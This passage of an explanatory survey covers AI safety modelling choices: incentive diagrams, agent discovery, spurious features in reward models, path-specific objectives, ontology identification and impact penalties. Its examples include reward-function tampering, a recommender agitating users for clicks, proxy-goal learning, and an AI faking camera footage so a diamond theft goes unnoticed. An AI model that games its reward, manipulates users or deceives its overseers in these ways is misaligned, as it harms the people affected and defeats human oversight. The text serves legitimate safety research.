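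One test of the method used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Another test used language models that had to work out which of two people received something. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

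If a small and a large model share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But they cannot tell from a high score what the interpretation is, and linear similarity may miss representations with a more complicated shape. The method also requires them to know which parts of a network lie outside its circuit, which is hard to determine when many circuits reproduce the same behaviour.

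## Choosing the nodes of an incentive diagram

Researchers can sometimes predict what an AI system will try to influence without looking inside its network. They draw a causal graph of the system and its surroundings, mark what the system chooses and what its designers reward, and look for paths between the two. They must first decide which variables to include as nodes and which nodes represent an agent's choices.

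### Influence diagrams and control incentives

An incentive diagram is usually a causal influence diagram, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines as a causal graph with probabilities that also has decision nodes and utility nodes. At a decision node, an agent acts according to a policy, a rule that can depend only on the nodes with arrows into the decision. Utility nodes represent the scores that the agent tries to maximise. All other nodes are ordinary variables, called chance nodes.

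In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which is a reason for an agent to influence a variable X as a means to its utility. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, changing only the first copy can change the expected utility. In symbols, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for some decision d, where U(X_d) is the utility if X alone responds as though the agent had chosen d.

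Suppose a recommender system chooses between a series of neutral posts and a series of polarising ones, and its utility is the number of clicks. The user starts out calm. Neutral posts keep the user calm, but polarising posts soon agitate them.

| Clicks per 100 posts | Neutral posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 40 | 30 |
| Agitated user | 20 | 60 |

The best policy is to show polarising posts, which get 60 clicks. If polarising posts left the user as calm as neutral posts would, they would get only 30. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind.

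Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends there. "Admits" means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive. A path therefore means that the incentive may exist, but it does not show how strong the incentive would be. If there is no path, no model with this graph has the incentive.

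Even then, the agent may change X as a side effect of pursuing something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes an instrumental control incentive from an intention. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas the incentive concerns whether control over the variable affects the utility of optimal policies. The two share graphical criteria.

### A garden sprinkler

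Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to turn on his sprinkler. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether the newspaper has arrived, so both have arrows into his decision. The weather affects the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and his utility is how green the grass is.

The only directed path from his decision to his utility is sprinkler → grass → utility, so he has an incentive to control the grass. He would also benefit from controlling the weather, but no directed path leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

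Adding soil moisture between the sprinkler and the grass would reveal an incentive to control soil moisture without changing the other conclusions. But merging variables can add a path to the diagram. Suppose the sprinkler leaves puddles that do not affect the grass, and the soil's mineral content affects the grass but is not affected by the sprinkler. Mr Jones has no incentive to control either the puddles or the mineral content. If the modeller merges them into "condition of the garden", the diagram gains the path sprinkler → condition → grass, and the modeller can no longer rule out an incentive to control the merged variable.

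Merging chance nodes can cause false alarms like this one, but it cannot remove an existing path. The modeller can miss an incentive only by making a different kind of choice.

### An actor and a critic

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, analyse a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the simplest case, there is only one action to choose, and the variables are:

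- Q, the critic's list of scores, one for each possible action;
- A, the action the actor chooses;
- S, the resulting state of the environment;
- R, the reward, which depends on the state;
- Y, the critic's score for the chosen action, which is the actor's utility;
- W = −(R − Y)², the critic's utility, which is highest when the score matches the reward.

The action affects the state, which affects the reward, which affects W, so the diagram has the path A → S → R → W. Both A and Q affect Y, which also affects W. The actor learns to follow the critic's scores, but this learning changes its rule for choosing actions, so there is no arrow from Q to A.

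| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Paths from a decision to its own utility | Incentive to control the state or the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Q | W | Q → Y → W | No |
| Coarse, with only A, S and R | A | R | A → S → R | Yes, both |
| Full, with two agents | A and Q | Y and W | A → Y for the actor, Q → Y → W for the critic | The single-agent criterion does not apply |

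The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed to the first diagram in 2019 as a reason to doubt this kind of analysis. The diagram looks reasonable but implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, which is wrong in practice. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 5. The critic learns these scores, and the actor goes right. If the environment changes so that going left brings 8, the critic updates its score and the actor starts going left. The actor and critic together therefore choose actions for their effects on the state and the reward.

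Kenton and colleagues consider the first diagram a mistake because it does not represent the actor as an agent. It has the same variables as the full diagram, but it labels the actor's decision, A, and utility, Y, as chance nodes. The other two diagrams are accurate. Applying the single-agent criterion to each agent in the full diagram would again show no incentive on the state, because neither agent's path passes through it. Kenton and colleagues therefore want a criterion for several agents that captures their joint influence.

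The coarse diagram captures this influence by leaving out the critic, so the critic's learning becomes part of how the actor adapts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that the one-agent model is an abstraction of the two-agent model, under a definition of abstraction that also covers the agents' decision rules. It also proves that the combined agent's utility is the reward. Two accurate descriptions of the same system can therefore contain different numbers of agents.

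### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to influence users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, the posts and this model both have arrows into predicted clicks. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over them.

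Whether this works depends on how the designers train the model. With the numbers from the earlier example, two methods give different results:

| Training data for the click model | Predicted clicks, neutral | Predicted clicks, polarising | What the recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts, each shown to a calm user | 40 | 30 | Neutral posts |
| Past series of posts | 40 | 60 | Polarising posts |

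In the second row, the data include users whom earlier posts had already agitated. The model therefore predicts 60 clicks from polarising posts even for a user who starts calm, and the recommender agitates users as before. The influence diagram is the same in both rows.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues were aware of this risk. They write that the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggest training it on posts offered individually. Later work on path-specific objectives develops this approach. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train such models on past user data, and that a reader cannot tell from the diagram alone which training method it assumes.

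### Adding a node for each mechanism

To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable. This node, called the variable's mechanism, determines how the variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the resulting mechanised causal graph, arrows can also run between mechanisms, for example when an agent changes its rule because its environment works differently.

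Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

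An experimenter can change a mechanism by making the same change in every round, so that the mouse has time to learn. Setting a variable in a single round gives the mouse no chance to adapt. Given a set of variables and enough experiments of both kinds, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds the decisions and utilities as follows:

1. For each ordered pair of nodes, including mechanisms, hold all the other nodes fixed and vary the first. Draw an arrow if the second changes.
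2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, stop W from affecting any other variable. If the arrow remains, W matters for its own sake.
3. Restore W's effects and stop V from affecting any other variable. If the arrow disappears, V was adapting because of its effects.
4. If the arrow passes both tests, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

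The mouse also adapts its decision rule to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop doing so if getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position. Position therefore fails the test in step 2 and is a chance node, while getting the cheese passes and is a utility node.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents maximise expected utility and that each agent's decisions can affect its own utility. They also assume that separate agents do not share a utility. If a robot and a human share one, the procedure labels them as a single agent.

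For the actor and critic, the procedure finds an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's decision rule, and another from the critic's decision rule to the actor's. It correctly labels A and Q as decisions of different agents.

For the recommender trained on past data, there is a path from the mechanism for users' later opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the recommender's decision rule. If polarising posts stopped agitating users, the model would, after retraining on new data, predict 30 clicks from those posts instead of 60, and the recommender would switch to neutral posts. Its policy therefore depends on how its posts influence opinions, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence. With the other training method, the predictions would stay the same, so there would be no such path.

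They conclude that researchers can trust a graphical incentive analysis only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of nodes other than decisions. Everitt and colleagues give a slightly different condition for using the single-decision criterion, which is that no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention. This condition also excludes the actor-critic case, because the critic's rule adapts when the state's mechanism changes.

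### How the choice of variables affects which agents appear

The procedure starts from a set of variables, and the labels it gives depend on that set. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. Three modellers include different variables:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
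| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If temperature used a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. In the first model, a change of scale changes the blueprint's mechanism but not the thermometer's, because the factory still builds whatever the blueprint shows. In the second model, the blueprint is part of the thermometer's mechanism, so the thermometer's mechanism changes. In general, the procedure may label the effects of a missing decision as decisions and the causes of a missing utility as utilities.

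The modeller also has to decide whether to include the process that created a system. An existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater started cooling the room, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy that training produces.

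Kenton and colleagues note that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure finds an agent. In an appendix, they work through the example of a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. If the graph has separate nodes for the first two rounds, it needs an arrow from the first round's reward, an ordinary variable, to the program's decision rule in the second round, a mechanism. A mechanised graph does not allow such an arrow, so the procedure would return an error. If the modeller removes the first round's choice and reward and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, the graph has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the decision rule, and the procedure finds the agent.

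They advise modellers to choose variables that people care about, either because an agent could use them to influence something or because they are valuable in themselves. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism. The usual rules about non-overlapping values and logical independence also apply. Modellers should say which nodes are mechanisms, because an earlier diagram caused confusion by drawing a policy as an ordinary variable.

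### Measuring goal-directedness

The distinction between variables and mechanisms is itself a modelling choice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that a modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if the model includes them. They propose a measure that needs no mechanism nodes and gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

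The measure uses a model of how an agent with a given utility function would behave at different levels of competence, if its choices were otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting level predicts the observed behaviour than random guessing does, in average log probability. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each half the time, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

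MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on the variables. The mouse that scores 0.69 for getting cheese scores 0 if the only target variable is which side it ends up on, because it goes to each side equally often, so a preference for one side would not predict its moves. But a utility function that can reward any action in any situation makes every deterministic policy look perfectly goal-directed. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very informative. They interpret the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

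The choice of goal matters too. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a small grid while avoiding a cliff. Enlarging the region from one square to four reduced the optimal agent's score for the actual reward from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But its score for the best-fitting utility function found stayed at about 35, because the agent consistently went to the nearest part of the region.

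In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that any measurement of agency depends on four choices: where the system ends, which causal variables describe it, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For the second, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' work. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave open how to make these choices.

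*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason it gives is that goals can always be more specific. A tennis player who wants to win may also want to win within a certain time, and such goals are generally hard to tell apart.

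*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than the system. It proposes three classes of information processing and holds that only systems capable of the highest class can be agents.

However, an answer that depends on the frame need not be arbitrary. Once a modeller has fixed the variables and the permitted interventions, experiments determine how an agent's decision rule responds. The actor-critic result also shows that descriptions with different numbers of agents can have a precise mathematical relation.

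### Diagrams as modelling aids

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw diagrams of proposals for building safe AI systems so that readers can compare them. They defend the freedom to choose how detailed a diagram should be, because they see a trade-off between including details and showing the big picture. But an accurate diagram must allow for every statistical dependence between its variables, and in general it should have a path from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside the system could affect Y.

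Within these limits, a modeller can split, merge or leave out nodes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw a diagram of an agent that learns a reward model from human feedback, and leave out the reward model to keep the diagram simple. They have to include the human's preferences, because these explain why different pieces of feedback correlate.

The flexibility in choosing nodes helps draw attention to a possible incentive. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has the path action → state → reward and treats the reward function as fixed. If the agent can modify the reward function, giving the function its own node reveals a second path, action → reward function → reward, and with it an incentive to tamper with the function. But anyone who uses a diagram to argue that an incentive is absent has to justify what the diagram leaves out. The standard diagram has no path through the reward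 function because it has no node for the function, so it provides no evidence that the agent would leave the function alone.

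## Choosing what a reward depends on

An incentive diagram takes the arrows into an agent's utility as given, but the designer of a reward has to choose them by deciding which features of the world the reward should respond to. Developers of language models usually train a second network, called a reward model, instead of writing the reward by hand. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train the reward model to score the chosen answers higher. The reward then depends on whatever features of an answer helped predict those choices, and the developers may not know what these features are.

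### A reward that follows length

Suppose people always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is longer in 90% of the training pairs. A reward that only counts words then ranks 90% of the pairs correctly and does equally well on new pairs from the same source.

A reward model can also detect signs of quality, such as a correct calculation, though imperfectly. Suppose these signs point to the better answer in 85% of pairs, and that their errors are independent of the errors made by judging on length.

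| | Share of pairs | How often the longer answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of quality favour the longer answer | 78% | 98% |
| Signs of quality favour the shorter answer | 22% | 61% |

In both rows, people choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. The reward model that best predicts their choices therefore always ranks the longer answer higher, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

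The developers now train a language model to get high scores. It can raise its score by repeating itself, which makes an answer longer but no better. The reward is therefore wrong every time we compare an answer with its padded version. The 90% came from observing answers in which length and quality varied together, whereas padding is an intervention on length alone.

Agents in simple games can show the same problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that got a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

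*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where a hidden variable affects both the quality and the length of answers, and the reward model is given only a noisy measure of quality. An ordinary reward model gives length a positive weight. A version with a causal correction gives it a weight of about zero, which is correct because length doesn't affect preferences in the simulation. With real data, researchers would first have to establish that length has no such effect.

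### Rewriting one attribute at a time

To find out whether a reward model responds to an attribute, we could compare the average scores of answers with and without it, but those answers may differ in other ways. For example, if the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos, this comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. We could instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes, but language models tend to change other things as well, such as correcting typos.

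Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They tested the method on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
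| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0, because neither has typos. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

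Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average effect under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption can easily fail for length. If the rewriter adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes one whenever it shortens one, the two rewrites still differ in content, and the estimated effect of length includes the effect of the example.

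Reber and colleagues also note that the instructions "make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" define different attributes, so a rewrite can be ambiguous in the same way as an intervention on total cholesterol. They advise researchers to read the rewrites and revise the instructions, and acknowledge that judging the result is subjective.

They then applied the method to leading reward models. The estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than simple averages suggested, and they concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such averages. One of the models had been designed to correct several biases in another, including length bias, but it had improved less than it first appeared and may have started to penalise complexity.

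In contrast, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a moderate preference for length using the same double rewrites. The study tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, with 100 questions for each of five attributes, and compared the results with majority votes from three people.

The reward models scored longer versions higher about 60% of the time and versions with lists higher 89.5% of the time. But the models' preferences differed from people's least often for lists, in roughly 15% of cases, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half of cases. A large effect is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and the researcher needs other evidence about whether the reward should depend on the attribute.

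The results for length also depend on what the rewriter added. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words.

*BiasReducer* (2026) handles imperfect rewrites differently. It learns a separate coordinate for each of seven attributes, plus one for changes shared by different kinds of rewrite. It does not use the shared coordinate when correcting the reward.

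### Training on chosen rewrites

Rewrites can also serve as training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as formatting, which only correlate with it. Their method, Crome, does not require a list of the spurious attributes:

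1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for the task.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.
3. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences.

The third step avoids rewriting spurious attributes directly. Srivastava and colleagues did try paraphrasing answers, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content too.

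With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome ranked 87.8% of the pairs in a standard benchmark correctly, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method for reducing spurious correlations. On a second benchmark, which alters answers without changing their meaning, Crome did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. With another base model, however, the earlier method scored higher on difficult chat questions, 64.8% to 61.7%.

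Crome moves the choice of variables to the first step, where a language model determines what counts as quality. Its theory also assumes that spurious attributes are not effects of causal ones. Length violates this assumption, because adding a missing step to a proof makes it longer. The ties are meant to help with such cases, but a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still favour it in relevant ones.

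### Correcting one attribute can shift the problem to another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers penalise long responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using a strong reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They did four training runs for each penalty.

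| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

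Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers but different starting models. In the first case, the correction works. In the second, it works but also shifts another spurious attribute. In the third, it shifts a spurious attribute without improving quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting any spurious attribute. The test results are identical in all four cases because the trained models produce answers that aren't in the test.

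Testing a corrected reward requires training a model on it, or at least using it to select among a model's answers, and then measuring both the quality of the answers and the spurious attributes other than the one corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found no report of this full test for any of them. The test would still miss any spurious attribute that the tester didn't choose to measure.

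Recent work shows that a list of attributes can easily miss something that affects the reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning increased the differences in how models responded to people from different demographic groups when the group was irrelevant to the question. One cause was that the reward model's scores depended on demographic cues in the prompt, which a list of attributes of the answer would not include. Researchers at MATS, a training programme in AI alignment, ran an automated search for unknown biases and found that a leading reward model often favoured answers with redundant spaces or made-up content.

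Finer variables can also make a bias easier to correct. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices, tests them by changing the answers, and combines them into specific mechanisms. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible ways to exploit one reward model. Training on examples built from such mechanisms made three reward models more robust.

### Removing the reward for changing a delicate variable

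Designers sometimes know which variable they are worried about but cannot say what value it should have. For example, they may not want a recommender to get more clicks by changing users' political opinions, but they can hardly specify which opinions to reward. For such cases, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change which effects of an action count towards the reward during training.

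They divide the state of the world into a delicate part and a robust part. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. The designers then calculate the reward for each action as follows:

1. Choose a default way of acting that does not depend on what the agent does.
2. Work out the values that the delicate variables would have under the default.
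3. Simulate the agent's action, but give the delicate variables these default values.
4. Use the reward from this simulation to train the agent.

The agent maximises U(a, Z_ā), where a is its action and Z_ā is the delicate state under the default action ā. Changing the delicate state can't raise U, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or by assuming that state stays at its current value. An example of the third approach is the recommender in the last section that used a model of the user's original opinions.

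In their main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. The third row below is a variation that describes the same situation with two variables instead of one.

| Variables that describe the person and the path | Delicate variable | What the agent does | Actual reward |
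|---|---|---|---|
| The person's position | None | Pushes the person and takes the short way | 10 |
| The person's position | The person's position | Takes the long way | 1 |
| Whether the path is clear, whether the person is dry | Whether the person is dry | Pushes the person and takes the short way | 10 |

In the second row, the simulation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them. In the third row, the simulation keeps the person dry but lets the push clear the path, which is all the agent needs. The designers tried to protect the person in both cases, but in the third row they classed the variable that earns the reward as robust.

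This does not forbid the short way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent in the second row will take the short way, because it can respond to the delicate state even though it has no reason to change that state.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked used the service more. They treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty with good recommendations. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in preferences and had little effect on accuracy or the change in loyalty. If loyalty had also been treated as delicate, the recommender would have had no incentive to build it.

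Users' preferences still changed, as they did somewhat even with random recommendations, because users always grew more interested in what they saw. The method removes an incentive to influence the delicate state, but it is safe only if side effects on that state are unlikely to do harm.

Rewarding an agent only for effects that follow permitted paths also requires a good simulation. Experiments cannot determine what the reward would have been if an action had affected the world only through those paths, except for effects within a single time step. Farquhar and colleagues write that the variables are difficult to define when "it is unclear how to carve up reality", and that deciding which of them are delicate is also a moral choice.

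### When an agent replaces its variables

These methods assume that the designers and the agent describe the world in the same variables. But a system that learns may replace its original description with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls such a description an ontology. If the agent's goal refers to things that are missing from the new ontology, the agent faces an ontological crisis. For example, a programmer might give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms may no longer be among its basic variables.

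De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old ontology to the new one. If U gives the utility of each state in the old ontology, and φ maps new states to old ones, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If the map is uncertain and gives probabilities for several old states, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would also avoid the problem, since those stay the same, but De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside and the agent might manipulate its inputs.

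To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each ontology simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the original ontology. The two ontologies' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match.

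He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A computer search found the map in the first two columns below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal.

| New position | Old position | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is old position 3 |
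|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as expected. But someone who wanted the agent in old position 3 may not want it in new position 4, and may not consider the middle position half as good.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large ontologies. The table shows the best map from ten searches, which often got stuck on worse ones. The method also matches states only by how they behave and what the agent observes. If the old ontology distinguishes a real diamond from a fake, but both behave identically and look the same to every sensor, the method cannot determine which new states contain the real diamond.

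### Finding human concepts in a model's own variables

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a similar example, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. It might choose actions that let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its variables.

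The developers would like to train a "reporter" that reads these variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on simple cases where people know the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter give the right answers in all of these cases:

- The direct translator calculates the human concept from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points.
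- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

If the developers use the human simulator's answers as a reward, the reward depends on whether people believe the diamond is there. This belief matches the diamond's actual presence in every training case, a closer match than the one between length and quality. The two differ when the system fakes the camera's view so well that nobody could notice.

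Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and call the problem of finding the right correspondence "ontology identification". They propose several penalties that might favour the direct translator and, for each penalty, look for a case where it fails.

| Penalise the reporter for | Why this might help | How it could fail |
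|---|---|---|
| Being complex | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translation could be even more complex if the predictor is very large |
| Using a lot of computation | The simulator has to reason through the human model | The human reasoning needed in training may be fairly easy |
| Using variables that the predictor calculates late | The simulator needs the final video | It may be clear early on that people will notice nothing |
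| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It could recognise the intended predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

They consider the second penalty more promising than the first, because a translator could reuse calculations the predictor has already done. They leave open whether a clever choice of training cases would make it work.

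One reply is to install more cameras and sensors. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may fail against a system that can make sophisticated enough plans. Another is to have AI assistants teach people what the predictor has learned, so that they can label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than producing an explanation that people can understand.

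Real networks may not reason this tidily. Christiano and colleagues argue that a method that works on real networks should also work in this simple case, and that messier reasoning would probably make the problem harder.

A more hopeful reply is that an AI system may use much the same concepts as people. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think large language models may do at least some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which a human concept must be a function of the system's latent variables, but not a method for finding that function.

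The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. It later studied how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, a more basic mathematical question that it described as central to its approach to the problem.

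## Choosing what an impact penalty measures

Path-specific objectives protect the variables that a designer has marked as delicate, while impact measures are meant to prevent side effects that the designer did not think of. An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if its reward does not depend on the vase.

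Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures the difference between the two states. The weight β determines how much the penalty counts. With a suitable weight, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, which brings a large reward, but will not break a vase to save a few seconds.

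Besides the penalty's weight, the designer has to choose the baseline, the features that describe a state, and the measure of difference. Any of these choices can change which of two policies gets the larger penalty.

### A vase and three specks of dust

Suppose one policy breaks a vase and another shifts three specks of dust on a shelf. The baseline is the room as it would be if the agent did nothing, and the penalty is the number of features that differ from the baseline.

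| Features of the room | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for shifting the dust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vase is intact, position of each speck | 1 | 3 |
| Whether the vase is intact, amount of dust | 1 | 0 |
| Position of each of the vase's ten pieces, position of each speck | 10 | 3 |

The room, the baseline and the counting rule are the same in every row. The ranking changes because every feature counts equally, so an object counts more if the designer describes it in more detail. The designer could give each speck a weight of 0.001, but would need to know how much dust matters compared with vases.

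Most people would agree with the second row. But in a computer chip factory, the position of a single speck can ruin a product, and a penalty based on the amount of dust would miss this.

### Reversals that come from the baseline

Now keep a single feature, whether the vase is intact, and put the vase on a conveyor belt. It will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The penalties at the end are:

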